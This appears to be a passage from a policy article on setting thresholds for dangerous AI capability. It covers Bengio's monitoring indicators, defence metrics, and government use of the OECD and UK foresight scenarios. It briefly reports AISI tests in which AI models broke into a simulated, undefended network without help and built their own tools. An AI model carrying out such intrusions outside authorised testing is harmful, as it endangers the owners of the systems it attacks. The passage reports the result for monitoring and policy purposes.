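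People will argue about whether AI has crossed the threshold. AISI's December result looks like a clear case of AI breaking into a well-defended network without help, but a minister who did not want to spend the money could point out that the network was simulated, nobody was defending it and the setup contained an error. For a threshold to be useful, whoever sets it has to specify in advance the test, the number of successes required and the body that decides whether it has been met.

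### What to monitor, and who is using the scenarios

Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring three kinds of indicator to reduce the uncertainty about where AI is heading:

- results on real-world tasks, as opposed to tidy benchmark problems
- the rate of algorithmic innovation, which affects how much compute a given ability requires
- the emergence of qualitatively new capabilities

There may already be a sign of the third. In the Zero Energy test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The rate of algorithmic innovation is harder to track, because estimates vary widely and companies publish little about their methods.

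All three indicators track what AI can do. To judge whether defences are keeping up, a government also needs other figures, such as how long hospitals take to install an urgent fix, how many months open models lag behind closed ones, and how long incidents inside companies take to become public. AISI already estimates the lag between open and closed models.

Governments helped develop the OECD's four scenarios, but none appears to have announced using them in planning. The nearest example is in the UK, where the Government Office for Science wrote its own five scenarios to support long-term planning across government. The document states that it is not government policy. The office's foresight team has offered to help departments apply the scenarios, but it is not yet clear which departments will accept.
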